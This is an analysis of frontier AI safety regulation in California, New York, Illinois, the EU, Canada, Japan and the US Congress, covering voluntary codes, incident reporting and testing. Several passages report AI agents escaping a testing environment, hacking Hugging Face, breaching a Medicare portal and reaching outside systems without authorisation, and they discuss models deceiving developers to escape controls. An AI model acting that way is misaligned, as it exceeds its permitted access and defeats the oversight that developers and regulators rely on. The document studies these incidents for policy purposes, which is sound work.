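California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill than the one that became law. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, including the ability to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance. If a model caused serious harm, fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

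Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how they were used, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

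In the findings of *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the legislature notes that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concludes that reporting should be mandatory and standardised. New York's legislature later adopted almost the same wording.

### Four promises in three statutes

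The table follows four promises from the voluntary codes into the state laws, as they apply to large frontier developers.

| Promise | Voluntary codes | California, from 2026 | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | By February 2025 (Seoul) | Must publish and follow one that covers ten topics | Same ten topics, described "in detail" | Same ten topics, from 2028 |
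| Test for dangerous capabilities | Before release (White House) | Must carry out any tests in its own framework and publish summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Report incidents | Share information about risks, with no deadline | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
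| Use outside evaluators | Outside testing (White House) | Must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The promise to publish a framework became law almost unchanged, but the statutes in the table require testing only indirectly. None orders a developer to test whether a model can, for example, help make a biological weapon. Instead, the developer must describe how it assesses such capabilities and then follow its framework.

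Suppose a company's framework promises an outside biological weapons test before every release, and the company skips one. Before 2026, it would have risked only damage to its reputation or perhaps a claim under consumer law. Now California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state's attorney general sue for up to $1 million per violation. The company could have avoided a violation by deleting the promise first, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

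Incident reporting now has an exact deadline, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, an incident counts if a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) are stolen or altered and someone is hurt as a result, or if a loss of control injures or kills someone. It also counts if it causes what the act calls catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

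In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Neither break-in is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so California would probably not have required a report unless the model had also deceived its developer. Both companies published information about the incidents voluntarily.

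Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers.

California's act has an unusual provision that could make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable against developers that choose to follow it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the guidance instead of the state's reporting rules, and any failure to meet the guidance violates the state act.

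### What New York and Illinois added and removed

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the substantially rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The original bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which gives the amended text, contains neither requirement.

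The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control has no direct counterpart in the three statutes. The limits on release in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE came closest, but neither took effect. The promise legally binds a company only if the company repeats it in its own framework.

New York went further than California in other respects. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, with large developers sharing its costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it at least every two years, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. More serious breaches, such as a company violating its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million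 for each one after that.

Illinois set the same maximum fines and added audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them in response to opposition and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

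The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

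The auditor checks compliance with the act's transparency section, which includes the company's duty to follow its own framework. If the company commits to little in its framework, a clean audit will show only that it met those limited commitments.

### The European code

The EU passed a binding law first and then produced a code to explain it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce risks of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Unlike the three state laws, the Act directly requires these providers to test their models.

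The Act includes little on how to do any of this. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the one on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act also requires adversarial testing, and the code generally calls for independent outside evaluators as well.

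Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories "streamlined compliance" and says enforcement against them will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act and can't be as sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

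Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, though xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (MLex, 2025). Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complaining of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If he is right, signatories have accepted more than the law requires, and a court might excuse a company that did less.

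The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, while California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million.

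Enforcement was still at an early stage in late 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that these concerned the summer's break-ins and that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests are not findings that either company broke the law, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

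Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This suggests that a duty to report had not yet given officials better information than the public had.

The EU has also turned the 2023 promise to mark AI-generated content into law. Since August 2026 it has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI output, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to label and mark content.

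### How hard each instrument is

On the three dimensions of legalization, the instruments score roughly as follows. The scores are judgements, and "moderate" covers a wide range.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Company frameworks, where no statute covers them | Low | Varies | Low |
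| California's SB 53 | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | High | Moderate | High |
| Illinois's SB 315 | High | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| EU code of practice, without the AI Act | Low | High | Low |
| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | High | Moderate | High |

Obligation is the easiest to score because, of these instruments, only the three state acts and the AI Act create legal duties. California unconditionally requires a company to follow its published framework, although the company can change the framework.

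The state laws score only moderately on precision because their paperwork requirements are exact but their safety requirements are vague. A court could easily decide whether a company missed the 15-day deadline, but it would find nothing in the statute to help it decide how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back. The Seoul commitments also set a clear deadline for publication and let each company set its own risk thresholds. The White House commitments were less precise, since a company could call almost any outside test "external red-teaming", their term for attempts by outsiders to make a model misbehave.

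The three states differ most on delegation. In all three, the attorney general can sue a company. California's agencies have little power beyond this. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York has an office that can write rules. Illinois relies on private auditors, who can find a breach but cannot penalise it or clarify the law.

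The EU's code of practice supplies most of the precision, while the AI Act supplies the obligation and the enforcement. A signatory therefore faces something close to hard law on all three properties, even though it was free not to sign. Under this form of co-regulation, the Commission can treat a breach of the code as a sign that the signatory has also broken the Act.

### Is a law without a standard worth having?

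Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. ARI mainly objects that the act binds companies to their own frameworks without requiring those frameworks to be adequate. A company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also objects that nobody systematically checks compliance, that no agency can update the rules, and that a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use doesn't have to reduce it.

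The act's text largely supports the objection. It requires each company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics but sets no minimum for any of them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers must likewise explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. ARI's example may be too extreme, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A statement that the company has no protocols might not meet that definition and could lead to a fine. But a company with very weak protocols could comply.

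The later laws address parts of the criticism. Illinois will check compliance, and New York can update its rules, but neither state judges whether a framework is adequate. Firms therefore have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, as they do with other pledges that can lead to lawsuits. But they must publish and justify material changes, so the public can at least see when this happens.

Defenders of SB 53 argue that legislators do not yet know what an adequate framework would contain. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that AI companies know the most about their models' risks, much as tobacco companies once knew more than the public about smoking. Disclosure lets outsiders compare the companies'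 methods. The committee also cites an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. Requiring companies to produce evidence lets legislators act before strong evidence is available.

This defence is reasonable if the disclosures are informative and someone acts on them. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and the summaries they send the state about the risks of using models internally are confidential. California will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews, but the narrow definition of an incident may mean there are few. As ARI points out, the expert group itself thought transparency needed independent verification.

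New York and Illinois built on California's SB 53 within a year, copying its text before anyone knew how well it worked. The evidence the law produces cannot have been their main reason, because both states acted before California's first summary of incidents, which is not due until January 2027. A better test of that evidence's influence will be whether any legislature uses the published frameworks to write minimum safety standards.

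### Canada and Japan

Canada issued a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament could pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill, introduced in June 2022, would have allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. It lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session, and the code stayed voluntary. The code scores low on all three dimensions, because it sets broad outcomes such as safety, fairness and transparency, and nobody outside the companies can enforce it.

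A company's home country does not determine how binding its commitments are. Cohere, a Toronto-based developer, signed both the Canadian and EU codes. It faces no penalty under an AI statute for breaking its promises in Canada, but in Europe the AI Act backs at least some of them.

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 but left its detailed advice for companies in non-binding guidelines. The act promotes AI research and use. Under it, businesses must cooperate with government policy and officials can investigate harmful uses, but it contains no penalties.

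## Which triggers are visible for frontier AI codes

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, so events in 2026 can't explain why either state acted, though they may explain what comes next. The US Congress is still deciding whether to pass a federal law, so researchers can look for triggers there before they know the outcome. This avoids studying only codes that became law, but any conclusion about Congress is provisional.

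### Break-ins by AI agents

Shortly before a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their agents had broken into outside systems, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The governor of Illinois had already signed SB 315 on 6 July. Legislators in California were trying to act before a disaster happened, an aim Governor Newsom shared even when he vetoed SB 1047.

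Australia offers better evidence for a crisis as a trigger. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government then announced new rules. Since the breach did little damage, the three-month delay may have mattered more politically than the break-in. Turning the announcement into law could also take a long time. Australia's previous attempt to regulate large technology companies, the News Bargaining Incentive, took twenty months to go from announcement to law.

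In Washington, the incidents gave supporters of legislation a new argument. On 16 September ten members of the House of Representatives, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked its leaders for an urgent response to what they called "warning shots". They noted in their letter, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, so the House had plenty to vote on. On the same day Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the break-ins and several whistleblowers' accounts as proof that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards.

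Letters are weak evidence of change because many of the signatories had wanted legislation for years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is a more useful case because her proposals changed. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill under which a federal centre would develop voluntary testing standards, but in October she proposed binding ones. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan in which a federal agency would set safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm compliance. It lists the risk that AI agents might escape secure testing environments, as had happened that summer.

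The sponsors of the main House bill, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft on 4 June, two months before the White House meeting. That draft already covered the risk of a model evading human oversight. As with the American drug law of 1938, the proposal came before the incidents, which have so far affected the urgency and content of the debate. The incidents do not explain the laws passed by the end of 2025 or the one Illinois passed in 2026, but they are a plausible cause of Australia's announcement and of the tougher proposals in the Senate.

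### Checking whether companies kept their word

Researchers have examined the companies' promises in more detail than governments have. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

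The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent.

Scores varied even more between commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was 17 per cent. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower one.) The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

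No company met all 30 indicators. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Germany's human rights survey, the compliance rate would have been zero.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so that summary would be unfair. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reason to keep the details private. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders cannot verify the commitments than that companies broke them. It also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

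The wording of the commitments made scoring harder. Companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to "advance" privacy, and the researchers had to invent a test for each. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

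The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer assessment, uses a different standard. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey up to 3 June 2026. They judged each company against their own views of good safety practice, regardless of what it had promised. The table compares the four companies that appear in both assessments.

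| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

An A would be worth 4.0. The companies appear in almost the same order in both columns, but a company that had met four-fifths of its promises could earn only a C. Either the promises were too weak or the reviewers' standards were very high. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and signed the September letter to the Senate. Encode, a group founded by one of the seven reviewers, also signed it, so readers who oppose regulation may discount the grades.

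Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers judged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to have weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds. Some of the companies made a pause conditional on what competitors did. This softening makes noncompliance difficult to document, because a company that changes its framework before acting against it commits no breach.

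Vague wording has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many of the commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

The study of the White House commitments cannot have prompted SB 53, because it first appeared in August 2025, when the bill was already before California's legislature. But the legislature itself found that some developers reported inconsistently, which is the closest thing to documented noncompliance behind any of the state laws. The laws mainly require disclosure, which fits that finding.

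The other parts of Germany's method are missing. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the federal testing programme that began in 2026 includes a target, a date for judging it or a promise to legislate if companies fall short. Germany's target of half of all large firms would also suit this industry badly. A percentage was the only practical test for 7,400 firms, but there are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, and ten could comply while the one with the most dangerous model did not. A government could instead name a few precise duties and promise to legislate if any leading developer failed to meet them. Without such a commitment, campaigners can cite a poor score, but no government has to respond.

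### How voluntary is federal testing?

The federal threat to AI companies weakened in 2025 and returned in another form in 2026. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing within days of taking office in January 2025, and that December he signed an order aimed at state AI laws, according to Gao. In May 2026, the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch him sign an order on testing the most capable models.

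The May order would have created no licences or penalties, but a few last-minute calls stopped it, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* says that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, passed on Silicon Valley's objections in the hours before the ceremony on 21 May. Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners, and the final order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

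Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners who will see the model next. The order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

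Officials completed the detailed framework by 3 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and that the benchmarks and thresholds are secret. At the meeting the next day, companies learned that the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and the public cannot tell which companies have declined.

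The government's use of export controls makes the programme look less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company would need a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and it lifted the controls on 30 June. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners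 at the government's request, and officials approved each partner.

The order's promise not to require licences did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what officials may do under the order's testing section, and export controls have a separate legal basis. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the result was in effect a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk.

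This argument has a gap. The testing framework did not exist in June, so the letter to Anthropic cannot have been punishment for staying out of it. No public evidence shows that officials have threatened export controls to make a company submit a model. But every developer now knows that the government can take a product off the market within days. Testing is legally voluntary, but a company with a closed model that worries officials would take a considerable risk by refusing.

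Like the inspections behind the 33/50 pollution programme, such a threat can support a code without a vote in Congress. It may also weaken the case for a law, since ministers and legislators can point to existing testing. But the secrecy has pushed some legislators towards a law. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's, and they called for a public framework set by statute. So far the threat explains why companies cooperate with federal testing much better than it explains any law.

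In Glachant's model, a code weakens when the threat of regulation fades. This may also help explain why the four companies weakened their pledges to pause after federal policy had turned against regulation. But the threat of state regulation was growing over the same period, and fiercer competition would have had the same effect.

### Who wants a single national law

The largest developers disagree about preemption, most sharply OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to carry out and uses up resources that companies could spend on safety research. His plan is to encourage states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws and then have Congress adopt the result. In its June blueprint for federal regulation, OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" (Khan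 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override stronger state safety laws. It also wants more from Congress than OpenAI does, including mandatory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block the release of dangerous models. Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have spent more effort opposing early restrictions on models, especially open-weight ones, than arguing over which level of government should impose them.

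OpenAI's position fits the theory that firms ask for uniform rules to save money, but only if the company is anticipating future costs, as American food manufacturers did. In 2026, complying with different state laws was not very expensive, since one set of procedures would satisfy most of California's and New York's requirements. Illinois's audits and any further rules from New York could raise the cost.

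Anthropic's position is harder to explain by compliance costs, since a company that cared only about those would not defend three state laws. It may believe the rules are needed, or expect them to burden its rivals more. Public statements cannot establish which motive it has, because what companies say can differ from what they do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

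Legislators have taken up the argument for uniform rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the main House bill present it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also says that a federal standard must deal with the state laws.

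The extent to which the federal bill would displace state laws has changed as the bill developed. The June draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections.

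The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower preemption clause. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. This won over some critics. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing organisation AVERI called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, partly because of the narrower preemption.

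The demand for uniform rules is the most visible pressure for a federal law, and it does not depend on another incident. It played no part in California's decision to act first, though it probably helped make New York's law similar. It can also work against hardening, because a company that wants relief from state laws may be satisfied with a federal statute that preempts them and puts little in their place.

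### Pledges in court

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. As in the case against Nike, the claim is that a company misled the public about its own product, so a court could penalise OpenAI without a new AI statute. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

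A ruling against the company would make developers more careful about calling a chatbot safe. It would have less effect on frontier AI codes, which mostly concern rare catastrophes and what a company will do in future. The suits also came a year after California's law, so they can influence only later laws.

The companies' safety frameworks have a more direct route to court. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity capability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as "High". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies, argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. By the time of the release, SB 53 required large developers to follow their published frameworks,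 which a year earlier had been only promises. If the Midas Project is right, California's attorney general might have a case, and a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

The prospect of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that, as American and European compliance deadlines approached, five companies published fuller frameworks, which sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. All of them except xAI had also weakened their pledges to pause. Fear of being held to their promises could explain this pattern, but so could competition, and nobody has yet compared the wording of companies covered by these laws with that of companies that aren't. At present, lawsuits are better evidence of how existing law can reach AI companies than of what leads legislatures to pass new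 law.

### The obstacles in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would harden the voluntary codes more than any of the state laws do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
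| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a federally licensed outside verifier |

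The minimum requirements address the main complaint about SB 53, which is that it holds companies to their own frameworks, however weak. The verifier would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard the state laws lack. That standard is vague enough that two competent verifiers could disagree about it. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

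In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might see this as protection after what happened to Anthropic in June, because time limits and court review would replace an unpublished letter. But officials could still restrict a model on another ground, such as ordinary export policy.

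Progress has been slow. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Some of its provisions changed in November, which suggests that negotiations were continuing, but the bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

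The Senate has also been working on its own bills. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Five days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that the main idea was to give developers a duty of care. They would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were doing so. On the three dimensions of legalization, such a duty would be high on obligation but low on precision until officials or courts worked out what "reasonable" requires.

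By October the Senate had more efforts under way, but they remained separate. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill, but Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, and her own plan had no legislative text. Cruz wanted "independent judges" of AI safety. All three favoured some federal role, but to pass a bill they would have to agree on a single text, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

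After that, the president has to sign, and the White House can be reluctant. In May, Sacks's calls stopped the order even though he had no formal power over it and it imposed no duties on anyone. A federal statute with fines and compulsory audits would face the same opponents, who would have much more at stake.

Control of Congress is due to change in January 2027. Roll Call noted before the elections that Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate. Cantwell supports binding standards, and as chair she would control which bills the committee considers. But her return would not raise Tsebelis's ceiling on a law if the most reluctant veto player is President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029.

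His administration's position does not fit a simple scale of strictness. It has rejected compulsory licensing in general while demanding a licence from one company, and it has opposed state AI laws while building a federal testing programme. It might accept a bill that gave the commerce secretary emergency powers and preempted state laws, even if it would reject one that required approval before every release. In the meantime, the states can keep legislating.
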